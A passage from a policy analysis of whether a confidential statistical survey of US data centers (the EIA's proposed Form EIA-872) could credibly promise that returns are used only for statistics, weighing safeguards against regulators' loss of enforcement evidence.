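The EIA provides the evidence closest to the data center question. Bournazian's *Survey Respondents' Perceptions on Data Confidentiality and Data Sharing* describes interviews the agency conducted in 2015 with the people who completed its forms at 57 energy companies. Two-thirds didn't know that the EIA shared company data with other federal departments, although about half the confidentiality text in its survey instructions covered this sharing. When asked whether the sharing concerned them, 74% said no.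 More were concerned about university researchers seeing their data (39%) than about the federal sharing. Their main reason for wanting confidentiality, given by 77%, was competition.

These answers suggest that many energy companies would report without a firewall, but the EIA was asking about itself, and only 57 of the 243 companies it contacted took part. The EIA's interview guide included a question about other agencies using the data for regulation, which is closer to what a company would fear, but Bournazian gives no separate result for it. A respondent who doesn't mind another department having the data might object if that department were investigating the company.

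A 2015 cybersecurity law allowed the Department of Homeland Security to monitor federal computer systems, which conflicted with the promise that only people bound by CIPSEA would see protected data. So in 2016 the EIA and three other statistical agencies interviewed 102 respondents about the existing pledge and possible replacements. *Applying A Responsive Design Approach For Drafting A Pledge To Protect Information* (Bournazian, 2019) reports the results for the EIA's 25 participants. When asked what the existing pledge meant, 40% said that the government would not publish identifiable information. Only two people (8%) said that the government would use their answers solely for statistics.

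Six of the 25 were concerned about the new wording, mostly because they didn't know whether Homeland Security staff would see their data or face the same penalties as EIA staff. Explaining more about access reassured some people but worried others who had not thought about it before. The EIA adopted a version that named the department in January 2017. The interviews show what people thought of the change, but not whether any company then changed its answers.

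The EIA's response rates are the strongest evidence against the idea that companies refuse to answer without a firewall. Bournazian gives rates of 90% to 100% for most EIA surveys, although CIPSEA protects only about a fifth of the data. The agency can require companies to answer, so these rates are weak evidence of whether they would answer willingly, and no evidence of whether their answers are accurate. Checking accuracy would require comparing protected and unprotected returns with an independent record, such as metered electricity sales.

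### From households to a few large companies

Most of the household studies measure whether people respond. A family can ignore a census form and wait for an interviewer, but a large company that is legally required to answer usually sends something back. The promise is more likely to affect how much detail the company gives, how carefully it makes its estimates and how soon it replies. The household studies offer little evidence on these points, apart from the citizenship test, in which some people left relatives off their forms.

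Companies also have lawyers, so losing the firewall may lead to late, minimal returns more often than to false ones. Scammon wanted returns that had not passed "through the hands of legal counsel", because he needed them quickly, before the final audit. If an investigator used one company's return in a case, lawyers at other companies would probably start reading the forms before they went out. Most would warn against a false answer, because giving one is a crime. They might also advise answering as late as permitted, interpreting each question as narrowly as possible and leaving out helpful explanations.

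The effect is concentrated among respondents who have the most to lose, and this is the finding that best applies to AI compute statistics. In a national household survey, those people may be a small part of the total, as taxpayers without Social Security numbers were in 2019. In an industry with a few large companies, a single worried respondent can distort the result. If a company with 30% of the industry's capacity understated its own figure by a fifth, the published total would be 6% too low, even if every other company reported accurately.

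## Whether a compute statistics programme could make the promise credible

The EIA may soon survey such companies. On 27 November 2026 it proposed an annual survey of every US data center with computing equipment designed for at least 1 megawatt (MW), about the average demand of 800 American homes. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), the agency expects about 1,400 respondents to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the new form, EIA-872, or nearly nine hours each. It plans to start in 2027, asking about the previous year, and to publish only aggregate results under CIPSEA.

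This is the nearest real case to a compute statistics programme, although it would mainly measure electricity, with computing secondary. The notice lists no questions and mentions only energy consumption and "energy-related physical and operational characteristics", which could include the number and type of servers.

The notice also leaves open whether companies must answer, but they probably will have to. The EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, wrote in April that he planned a mandatory survey, and he has the power to run one. Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter citing a 1974 energy law that requires the owners of facilities engaged in "major energy consumption" to give the administrator the data he prescribes.

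Companies can comment until 26 January 2027, and the White House budget office must then approve the form before the government can penalize anyone for ignoring it. A Federal Register notice for Form EIA-847, the EIA's new annual survey of manufacturers' energy use, appeared in May 2026 as part of the same approval process. Data center operators should read the exact wording of the pledge during that process. A promise to publish only aggregates would keep their individual data from the public but would not bar its use in enforcement. The reference to CIPSEA suggests that the EIA also intends to promise exclusively statistical use, but the form itself has to contain that promise.

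### The pilots

In March 2026, the EIA (2026) began three voluntary pilot studies, with online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each to report on at least one data center. The questions covered annual electricity use, on-site generation, cooling, floor area and servers, though each site got only some of them. On 9 April, the EIA (2026) wrote to Senator Elizabeth Warren that a second round would cover at least three more states and that both rounds would finish by 30 September.

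Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots when the EIA proposed the full survey, eight weeks after that deadline. The most important missing result is the response rate. Because the pilots were voluntary, it would be the first direct evidence of how readily data center companies report to a statistical agency.

The Public Utility Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's electricity market, ran its own survey of data centers. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in June that only 28 companies had replied, covering 92 facilities, some of them not yet built. Legislators noted that this was a small fraction of the state's data centers, and one called it "pretty pathetic". Companies may have been unwilling to confide in a regulator, but the commission may also have sent out few forms, and companies ignore forms for many reasons. The EIA surveyed the same industry in Texas that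 year, so researchers could compare the two surveys if the EIA published its Texas response rate.

The EIA has reason to proceed slowly. In 2024 it used emergency powers to survey cryptocurrency miners, whose data centers also use a lot of power. Kearney reported for Reuters in March 2026 that two companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive, and the agency then halted it. In the settlement, the EIA agreed to destroy the answers it had already received.

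### Accountability and the pledge

The senators who pressed for a mandatory survey want to use it partly to check whether companies keep their promises, a use that CIPSEA forbids. On 4 March 2026, seven technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to "build, bring, or buy" enough new power for their data centers and to pay for the necessary grid upgrades. Three weeks later, Warren and Senator Josh Hawley asked the EIA to require annual reports "to ensure adherence to these commitments". They wanted the reports to cover hourly and peak consumption, the prices companies paid, and how much energy AI servers used compared with ordinary cloud computing, and they recommended making the information public.

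To check whether one of the seven companies had kept its word, an official would have to look at that company's return and act on it, which is a nonstatistical purpose. The EIA could publish a table for the seven as a group, which might show that they had bought only 80% of the power they needed, but not which of them had fallen short. If the table showed 100% or zero, however, readers would know that every company had complied or that none had, and the EIA might have to withhold it.

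Abbey's reply to Senator Warren didn't mention confidentiality. Warren's office announced the plan in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), which described the information as necessary to hold companies accountable. The senators' aim is reasonable, since households may end up paying for power lines that data centers need. But a company's lawyer who reads that announcement alongside a pledge to use the data only for statistics will wonder whether to believe the pledge.

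Congress can pursue the same aim without overriding the confidentiality of the returns. According to the announcement, Warren opened her own investigation of technology companies in December 2025 and obtained new commitments from them the next month. A company could also consent to the release of its return, if the EIA's administrator agreed. Congress could also create a separate report that carried no statistical pledge. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes mandatory and "disaggregated" reporting to the EIA. It cites estimates of the energy used by one language-model query that range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

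The EIA could legally run both systems, but it would have to keep them clearly apart. A company that got two forms from the same office, asking for similar figures under opposite promises, could easily confuse them. The Clean Cloud Act of 2025, a bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, would add to the confusion by authorizing both the EIA and the Environmental Protection Agency, a regulator, to collect data centers' electricity figures.

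### Reports designed for oversight

Other governments and agencies have designed reports that officials can act on. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls on AI chips, proposed quarterly reports from American companies that were training, or planned to train within six months, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The proposal also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster that size draws more than 100 MW, so BIS would have collected data on far fewer sites than the EIA expects to. It would also have asked about safety tests and how companies protected their models from theft.

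BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President demand information from industry. The section's confidentiality clause bars officials from disclosing information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the President determines that withholding it would be contrary to the interest of national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule risks a year in prison. But the clause is not a firewall, because it doesn't stop the government from using a report against the company that filed it.

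In January 2024 the department had also proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The proposal was meant to monitor customers, so a pledge to use the data only for statistics would have defeated its purpose.

Both proposals lost support when President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI in January 2025, though the cloud proposal still had some basis in an order from Trump's first term. Neither appears to have become a final rule by December 2026. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act will expire unless Congress renews it.

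The European Union has gone further. Since 2024, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing demand, half the EIA's threshold, have had to report on energy, water and waste heat every year. The third deadline fell in May 2026. The EU publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual centers confidential, but its rules don't promise, as CIPSEA does, that officials will use those figures only for statistics.

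The EU's AI Act is openly an enforcement tool. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and the Commission can then impose extra safety duties. Officials must protect trade secrets. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

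American energy regulators are getting some of the facts from utilities. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report based on an article in JD Supra, says that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a register of customers that draw 50 MW or more. It also says that on 1 December Congress passed a bill requiring the EIA to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, its annual survey of utilities. Vincent's *5 Things You Didn't Know About BAAJA and Data Centers* (2026) calls the bill the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act.

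The EIA already publishes most of what it collects on Form EIA-861, utility by utility. If it publishes the new items the same way, it could reveal a large data center's electricity use through one form while promising on another to protect it. This wouldn't break the promise, because the figure would have come from the utility. But the company may not see the difference, so the EIA should decide how to treat the new items before it sends out Form EIA-872.

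### Few respondents, visible from above

A statistical agency can usually hide a company's figures among those of many others, but there are few large AI data centers. A database kept by Epoch AI, a research group, covered 96 of them in the United States and abroad in the spring of 2026. Together they had 15.1 gigawatts of computing capacity. The average was about 157 MW, more than 150 times the size of the smallest site on the EIA's form. The EIA also counts a campus as one facility if its buildings share power and cooling, which makes its largest respondents even larger.

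State totals will be among the most useful figures and the hardest to publish. Aldern (2026) reports in *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* that very large data centers account for at least 10% of the electricity sold in at least four states, but that their operators are reluctant to disclose what each site uses.

Statisticians often test a total by asking how closely the second-largest respondent could use it to estimate the largest. That company can subtract its own figure, x₂, from the total, T. What remains is the largest company's figure, x₁, plus everyone else's. If everyone else's figures are small, the estimate is close. The total fails the test when

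T − x₁ − x₂ < p × x₁

where p is a percentage that the agency chooses.

Suppose four campuses in a region draw 900, 500, 100 and 50 MW, and p is 10%. The two smallest add up to 150 MW, which is more than 10% of 900, so the total of 1,550 MW passes the test and the agency could publish it. But if the second-largest company has outside estimates of the two smallest campuses that are accurate to within a fifth, it can subtract those and its own figure from the total and learn its largest rival's figure to within 30 MW, or about 3%.

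Such estimates already exist. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers find sites through news and satellite images, then estimate their power and computing capacity from the images, permits and company disclosures. They count cooling equipment from the air and look up permits for gas turbines. For Meta's site in New Albany, Ohio, they estimated about 691 MW of power and a construction cost of $18 billion, TechSpot reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that another firm, SemiAnalysis, sells similar estimates to companies, so a competitor that can pay for them will know more than the public does.

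The EIA therefore has to test its tables against both what outsiders can already estimate and what respondents know about themselves. It can at least add random noise to its figures, since the Commerce Department's ban on that method doesn't apply to the EIA.

A company has less reason to hide a site's capacity from the EIA if anyone can estimate it from a photograph. The promise matters most to companies on questions about operations, which are harder to see. Epoch AI finds that average consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, so a 1,000 MW campus might be drawing 600 MW or 800 MW. The company's return would give the actual figure. It might also show which chips the company runs and how much of the site it uses for AI, and competitors would pay for that information.

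Security agencies may want the same details, though they rarely took such an interest in paper mills. Suppose a company reports 20,000 AI chips in one year and 12,000 in the next. An export investigator would want to know where the other 8,000 went. Counterintelligence officers might want to know which sites a foreign adversary would most like to sabotage, and they could argue that reading the returns would protect the companies.

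### Who could break the promise

If the EIA collected the returns under a proper CIPSEA pledge, the 1991 Justice Department opinion that made it share company data would no longer apply. Anyone who wanted to use a return against a company would have to obtain it some other way.

The EIA's own staff could leak a company's data, and the company might never find out, because the Trust Regulation has the agency report unauthorized access to other officials, not to the company. The EIA also lawfully admits some outsiders to its headquarters. PolicyRisk's *EIA Invites Comments on Safeguarding Confidential Energy Data* (2025) reports that these visitors must complete training on CIPSEA and sign a nondisclosure agreement, and that their employers must sign an access agreement. The agency could also make special tables for a regulator without telling anyone, but respondents would see the change if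 it dropped the pledge from a later year's form.

To obtain the returns, the Secretary of Energy would need the cooperation of the administrator, who controls access to them under the Trust Regulation. The Secretary could ask the President to appoint a more cooperative administrator, who could then designate department staff as agents. The appointment would be public, but the designations might not be. The new agents would still have to use the returns only for statistics. If they secretly broke that rule, the company might not suspect it until an investigator's questions suggested knowledge of its returns.

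Before a court could order the EIA to hand over the returns, it would have to decide that CIPSEA does not shield them from discovery. The EIA would probably win that argument, and in an ordinary lawsuit the company would probably hear about the demand. It might not hear about a grand jury's demand to the EIA, because grand juries work in secret. But an investigator has little reason to fight the EIA when he can subpoena the company's own copy, and the company would know about that immediately because it would receive the subpoena. This is the easiest way to get a return, since it requires no new law, disloyal official or novel legal theory.

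In an emergency, the President would need Congress to suspend CIPSEA, as Roosevelt did to suspend the census law. A modern president could instead use section 705, if it were in force, to demand the figures and copies of the form from the companies, and the companies would know about this too.

The President's lawyers might also conclude privately that some security law already overrides CIPSEA. The Justice Department's 2010 opinion protected only census data and stayed secret for years, and an opinion against the EIA's respondents could stay secret for years too. This is the hardest breach for a company to detect, because everyone involved would believe they were obeying the law.

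Congress could lift the confidentiality protection with one clearly worded sentence, and it could apply the change to returns already filed, as it did with the census in 1942 and education surveys in 2001. Companies would be able to read the law, and their lobbyists might have a few weeks to oppose it. But neither of those earlier laws required officials to notify the respondents whose answers they had read, so a company could know that officials were allowed to read its return without knowing whether they had.

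### Three possible homes for the survey

The Census Bureau, the EIA or BIS could run a survey of computing capacity, and the choice of agency affects how easily each of these people or institutions could break the promise.

| Who might break it | Census Bureau | EIA | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency | Has no enforcement work | Has no enforcement work, but also collects unprotected data | Investigators work in the same agency |
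| The department | Also contains BIS | Sets energy policy and efficiency standards | Same department as the Census Bureau |
| A court | Returns privileged, file copies immune | Returns probably privileged, file copies exposed | Little protection under section 705 |
| The President | Would need a new law | Would need a new law | Could already use the reports for enforcement |
| Congress | Would have to override Title 13 clearly | Would have to override CIPSEA | Need not change anything |

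BIS is the least credible choice. It could legally make a CIPSEA pledge, but the staff making it would work beside export investigators, who have the strongest motive to break it. Companies would have to trust those investigators not to look at the data. BIS is also not one of the recognized statistical units to which the Trust Regulation applies. It is better suited to collecting reports for enforcement.

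The Census Bureau has the strongest law, but it is in the same department as the export investigators. The fine for not answering is very small, and the ban on adding noise would make the bureau's local tables harder to protect.

The EIA knows the industry, can compel answers and is in a different department from BIS. On balance, it is the best place for questions about energy, provided someone solves the problem of file copies. Questions about chips are harder, because the EIA has a weaker case for needing the answers and BIS has more reason to want them.

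The EIA and the Census Bureau could also share the work. The Census Bureau has collected the survey of manufacturers' energy use for the EIA. If it did the same for data centers and collected the answers under Title 13, the copies companies keep would probably be immune from subpoena. EIA staff could help write the questions and analyze the results as sworn temporary staff of the Census Bureau. This arrangement would be slower and would also have the Commerce Department's problems, but it might give companies better protection without waiting for Congress.

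### Safeguards

Congress could close the easiest route to the data by giving companies' file copies of CIPSEA forms the immunity it gave file copies of census forms in 1962. That would stop courts from obtaining the forms from companies, and could stop the President from doing so under section 705. The immunity should cover attachments and explanatory notes, which officials thought the 1962 amendment left exposed. It should not cover the underlying electricity bills, because companies could then hide ordinary business records by reporting them.

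Until Congress acts, the EIA could show companies their previous year's answers on a secure website instead of telling them to keep a copy. This would update the FTC's 1962 idea of lending out old forms. It would help a little, but a judge might order a company to log in and print the page.

A disclosure log would mainly be a check on the agency and its department. Besides keeping the access records that the Trust Regulation requires, the EIA could publish every request from another agency for individual returns, with the reason given and the answer. It should keep a copy of the log outside the Energy Department, perhaps with Congress's auditors, since the 1943 list of names came to light only through copies kept outside the Census Bureau. An official with the legal power to release a return could still do so, but the log could make him explain why.

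Notice to respondents would give a company time to go to court. A rule modeled on the ten days' warning that the EIA promised oil companies in 1978 could apply to any release outside the statistical agency, including one that government lawyers had approved in secret, which is the breach companies are least able to detect. But a judge could order the EIA not to warn companies, and an emergency law could cancel the notice along with the pledge.

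Early deletion is the only one of these measures that protects past returns from Congress and the President, because neither can obtain returns that no longer exist. If 1,400 companies answer every year, the EIA will have 14,000 returns after ten years if it keeps everything, but never more than about 2,800 if it deletes each year's returns after two years. An emergency law could still expose the returns not yet deleted, and it could order the EIA to stop deleting.

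Deleting old returns would make it harder for statisticians to catch errors and revise their figures, and for researchers to study how an industry changes. Federal agencies also need the National Archives' approval before they destroy records. The EIA could keep the totals permanently and delete the most sensitive answers first, such as the number of chips at each site. It would have to announce the deletion schedule before the first survey, since deleting returns after an investigator had asked for them would look like concealment and might be a crime.

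Collecting less data protects a company against everyone who might want it. The EIA could ask for computing capacity in broad ranges, leave out customers' names and skip questions about individual chip models. Ranges would work badly for the biggest sites, because an open-ended category such as "over 500 MW" would hide much of the industry's growth. Sampling wouldn't help much either, because an agency can survey a few small data centers and estimate the total for all of them, but it has to include the largest ones, whose owners have the most to lose.

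Some questions may suit a method in which the agency never sees individual answers. Each company splits its figure into random-looking pieces and sends them to separate computers, which can add up the total only by working together. Employers in Boston have reported pay data this way for a study of the wage gap between men and women. Even under a new law, no official could read a single company's return unless the operators of those computers combined their pieces. But the statisticians couldn't check individual answers for mistakes either, and with so few large companies, one misplaced decimal point could ruin the total.

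The EIA could adopt a public log, a notice rule and a deletion schedule without a new statute, though the deletion schedule would need the Archives' approval. Companies that want these measures can ask for them in their comments on Form EIA-872.

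## What the promise would cost regulators

A firewall that protects companies also prevents regulators from using a company's statistical return as evidence. They have to collect the same facts on a second form, and they need more time to build a case from other sources. A statistician who notices a danger in a return may also have to keep quiet about it. For data centers, a second form would cost respondents about a million dollars a year. The statistician's silence would usually do no harm, but in rare cases the harm could far outweigh the cost of all the forms.

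### Evidence that investigators can't use

Losing a return as evidence matters only if the investigator can't get the same facts elsewhere. If a state accuses a data center of drawing more power than its permit allows, the utility's meter readings are better evidence than the return, so the firewall hardly weakens the state's case. But if the state needs to know how many AI chips a company had in one building last June, the return may be the only document that gives the total. Without it, an investigator would have to reconstruct the number from invoices and shipping records.

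Anderson and Seltzer point out that the principle of statistical confidentiality is not obvious to most officials who enforce laws or collect taxes. To them, a government file they can't open looks like waste. Celler made that complaint to Congress in 1962, but it overstates the loss, because some of the evidence in the file wouldn't be there if investigators could read it.

Suppose ten companies have broken a rule, and eight of them include the figure that reveals the violation in a statistical return because they trust the pledge. If investigators could read the returns, perhaps only three would still include it. The firewall therefore keeps three cases from investigators, not eight, or two if they would have discovered one of the three anyway. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

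### Asking twice

The cost of a second form is easier to estimate. According to Voltgrid News, the EIA's notice for its proposed data center survey, Form EIA-872, values respondents' time at $94.94 an hour. The yearly cost is therefore

12,200 hours × $94.94 = $1,158,268

or about $827 for each of the 1,400 respondents. A separate enforcement form of the same length would cost about the same again. It might cost less, because the staff would already have gathered the figures and a regulator might need them only from the largest sites. If 50 respondents had to file it, the total would be about $41,000, which is trivial beside the cost of building a large data center.

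The Labor Department has long collected workplace injury figures twice. Its Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers to produce statistics. In 1995 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects workplaces, started its own annual collection from about 80,000 establishments in hazardous industries. OSHA acknowledges that its collection paralleled parts of the BLS survey, and says it used each establishment's injury rate to help target enforcement. GAO's *Occupational Safety and Health* puts the money available for OSHA's collection at about $2.6 million a year from 1996 to 1998, or roughly $32 per establishment.

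OSHA chose the industries mainly from BLS data and then used its own form to find the dangerous workplaces within them. A data center regulator could similarly use published totals to decide which part of the industry to examine and its own form to decide which companies. Having to report to both agencies still annoys employers. OSHA moved to electronic reporting in 2017, and BLS says the two agencies are working together to reduce the overlap.

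A regulator should worry more about the quality of the answers than about the cost of the form. A company's lawyers will read an enforcement form closely because they know an investigator will too. They can make the company's answers less useful without making them false, by choosing the narrowest definition of a "cluster" or leaving out an explanatory note. FTC staff apparently expected this in the 1950s, when they rejected Goldfield's suggestion that they send out the census questions under their own name.

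Companies that answer the enforcement form cautiously might do the same on the statistical form. An investigator can subpoena a company's copy of a CIPSEA return and compare it with the enforcement form, so a careful lawyer would want the two to match. The enforcement form might then make the statistical form less informative, which would hurt statisticians as well as regulators.

The injury figures would be a good way to test whether employers are less frank with inspectors, since some employers report to both agencies. Researchers would have to compare what the same workplace told each agency. A gap between the agencies' totals wouldn't show a difference in frankness, because OSHA says the collections also differ in coverage, data cleaning and review.

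The government could avoid duplication by having companies report only to the regulator, which would give the statisticians a copy. This arrangement is the cheapest, and functional separation allows it, but the statisticians would then have only answers that companies had written for an enforcement agency.

### Delay

In the *St. Regis* case, the Supreme Court ruled 29 months after the FTC declared the company in default. That is an extreme example, because the company fought over the file copies all the way to the Supreme Court. Most subpoenas for ordinary business records take much less time.

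A regulator that wants to send a new form to a whole industry must first get approval from the White House budget office. EIA's *Agency Information Collection Extension with changes*, the first notice for its new survey of manufacturers, dates from 9 February 2026. The second notice appeared in the Federal Register 12 weeks later, on 5 May, with approval still pending. The Paperwork Reduction Act doesn't apply to an investigation of a particular company, so a regulator that already has a suspect can move faster.

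Delay matters more for AI than it did for antitrust. A merged paper company will still be there in two years, but a company can train a large AI model in weeks. At 40% of its top speed, a cluster just big enough for the Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal would reach that proposal's threshold for training runs in

10²⁶ operations ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰ operations a second) = 2.5 million seconds

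or about 29 days.

An open statistical return wouldn't solve this problem, because the EIA's survey will ask about the previous year. If a company switched on a new cluster in January 2027 and finished training a model in February, the cluster would first appear in a return filed in 2028. Most of the delay would come from the survey's annual schedule rather than the firewall. A regulator that needs to know about training runs as they happen needs a faster report of its own.

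### A cluster missing from the register

Suppose Congress required companies to register with a safety regulator every cluster above the size in the 2024 proposal. An EIA statistician checking a company's return sees that it has a cluster above that size. She has a copy of the register, which she is allowed to use to check her statistics, and the cluster isn't on it.

She can call the company to check the figure, and she can include the cluster in her totals. She can't tell the regulator, because the U.S. Code would count that as a nonstatistical purpose. CIPSEA's exception for false answers doesn't apply, because the company told the EIA the truth. The company could consent to disclosure if the EIA's administrator approved, but a company that has deliberately avoided the register is unlikely to consent.

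She could suggest printing a reminder about the registration law on every respondent's form. That would reach a company that had overlooked the law, without using anyone's return. A letter to this company alone would be much more doubtful, because she would be using its return to decide whom to warn about a legal duty.

The EIA's ordinary tables might also help the regulator. If they showed 14 clusters above the threshold and the register listed 13, the regulator would know that one was probably missing, unless the two agencies had counted differently. If the EIA also published that all 14 clusters draw a total of 2,850 MW, and the 13 registered ones draw 2,600 MW, the regulator could work out that the missing cluster draws 250 MW. With that figure and some satellite photographs, the regulator might well find the company. The EIA might therefore have to round or withhold the total, even though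 the table names nobody.

The regulator could also find the cluster without the EIA's help. A cluster of this size draws more than 100 MW, so it should appear in the federal energy regulators' planned register of customers that draw at least 50 MW. Satellite images may show its cooling equipment, and chip sellers know where they shipped their products. Once the regulator suspects a company, it can use whatever inspection and subpoena powers the registration law provides. It could subpoena the company's copy of the return.

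A less conspicuous cluster would be harder to find. A company might link four sites of 30 MW each, all below the energy regulators' threshold, or rent part of a large campus that looks like an ordinary cloud data center. If the return were the only clue, the regulator wouldn't know where to use its powers. The company could train models without any safety tests the law required, perhaps for years.

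How much the regulator loses because of the firewall in that case depends on why the cluster is missing from the register. If the company misunderstood the law, it would probably have reported the same figure to the EIA without a firewall, so the regulator has lost a chance to correct the mistake. If the company is hiding the cluster, it probably reported the figure only because it trusted the pledge, so without the pledge the EIA would have had no figure to share.

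The statistician would be in an uncomfortable position under either explanation. If the model later caused harm, she or her boss might have to tell a congressional committee that the agency had known about the cluster and had said nothing because the law required it.

### Letting regulators read the reports

Some laws avoid this silence by letting officials read a company's report while restricting what they may do with it. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in critical industries to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

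The U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating or punishing a company on the basis of incident information "obtained solely through reporting directly to the Agency" (CISA). Because of the word "solely", regulators can still act on what they learn elsewhere. The bar also doesn't apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies satisfy its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA. The reports may also inform new cybersecurity rules.

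Federal officials may use CIRCIA reports to identify and counter cyber threats, to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and to protect children. They may also use them to investigate and prosecute crimes connected with the reported attack and some other offenses, including fraud, espionage and theft of trade secrets. These permissions are broader than CIPSEA's, but CIRCIA protects a company's paperwork better. Nobody may use the report, or drafts and other documents the company created only to prepare it, as evidence or obtain them through discovery. A data center operator has no such protection for its copy of an EIA form.

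CIRCIA also lets CISA ask a company for information if it has reason to believe the company failed to report an attack, and it gives the answer the same protection as a timely report. In the example of the missing cluster, a similar rule would let the regulator ask a suspected company for an explanation without immediately using the answer to build a case against it.

There are no results to show whether companies trust these rules. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final regulation. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the regulation had been under White House review since 1 October and that so far only federal civilian agencies had to report.

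The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers information that companies volunteer, such as the technical signs of an attack. According to the U.S. Code (2015), governments may not use this information to regulate "the lawful activities" of a company, or anything the company does to comply with mandatory standards. The word "lawful" makes this a weaker restriction than CIRCIA's, since an enforcement agency usually investigates activities it thinks are unlawful. The exceptions for threats of death, serious harm and certain crimes are much like CIRCIA's. An official who sees a danger may pass the information on, but the Act doesn't require it.

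One of these exceptions lets officials use shared information to prosecute listed crimes, and the 2015 Act requires inspectors general to report to Congress every two years how many times officials have done so (U.S. Code, *Protection from liability*). Companies can therefore see whether officials use the exception as narrowly as its wording suggests.

The protection itself is less dependable. The Act has already lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and a stopgap keeps it in force only until 11 December 2026. Three dozen business groups have asked Congress to renew it (Geller, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026). Their campaign shows that companies value the Act, but not necessarily for its limits on regulators. The groups want to keep its protection from liability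 through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

### Fifty years of aviation reports

Aviation has a much longer record. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner on its way to Dulles Airport in Virginia misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and the plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake and just missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

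The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses and disciplines pilots, set up a reporting program in 1975 but received few reports. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) attributes this partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions, whose participants believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run the program, and NASA began doing so in April 1976.

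A pilot who sends NASA a safety report writes their name on a strip at the top of the form. NASA returns the strip as a receipt, normally without keeping a copy, then removes anything else that could identify the people involved. According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may not use a report, "or information derived therefrom", in an enforcement action. This bar is stricter than CIRCIA's in one respect, because it expressly covers leads an investigator might get from a report.

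NASA makes an exception for accidents and crimes, which it refers to the authorities with the names still attached. The FAA may also punish a violation it discovers some other way. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the incident to NASA within 10 days, didn't break the rule deliberately and has had no violation in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or incompetence. It gives pilots a personal reason to report, which respondents to statistical surveys don't have.

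NASA says it now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. It has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, about one for every 280 reports. It acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the program has prevented. The FAA wrote in 2021 that confidentiality had never been breached under NASA's management.

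Reports increased after NASA took over, which is the best evidence that it matters who receives them. But the FAA also negotiated the terms of immunity and anonymity with pilots' and other aviation groups, which then encouraged their members to take part, so the change of recipient may not explain the whole increase. The reports also come from individuals about particular incidents, whereas a data center survey would ask companies for routine figures.

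The program made enforcement harder. At first, one timely report protected everyone involved in an incident, including people who hadn't reported it. In 1979 the FAA's administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending this "blanket immunity" because the agency believed it prevented proper enforcement of its rules. Pilots' groups objected, and he settled for a compromise. Today a person must prove that he or she filed a report to receive the waiver.

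NASA can also pass on an urgent danger without saying who reported it. One alert in 1979 led an airport to resurface a runway that was slippery in the rain. The EIA could probably do the same under CIPSEA, which restricts data in identifiable form. If several data centers reported fires in the same kind of backup battery, the agency could publish a warning without naming them. But this wouldn't help with the missing cluster, because the regulator would most need to know which company has the unregistered cluster and where it is.

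### An exception for emergencies

Congress could instead keep the firewall for ordinary enforcement and allow statisticians to disclose a return in an emergency, as the Privacy Protection Study Commission proposed for individuals' records. A rule is hard to defend if it forbids an official to warn others when she believes people are about to die.

The exception also has a political argument in its favor. If a statistical agency kept silent before a disaster, Congress might react by removing the firewall altogether. A narrow exception enacted beforehand might prevent such a hasty reaction. History gives this argument only mixed support. Congress hurriedly opened the census in 1942 and education surveys in 2001, but in 2001 it left the census alone, although Title 13 had no emergency exception either.

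The education surveys also show that an exception can remove part of respondents' protection without immediately helping investigators. Investigators had not asked for any data in the first eight months, though they may have needed the power later.

An exception could make people safer even if some companies with something dangerous to report stopped reporting it. Opponents usually argue that companies would do this, and some probably would. But under a complete firewall, the regulator learns about none of these dangers from the returns, so it would learn more even if only one company in ten still reported honestly. The statistics would suffer, because the other nine companies' figures would be missing or wrong.

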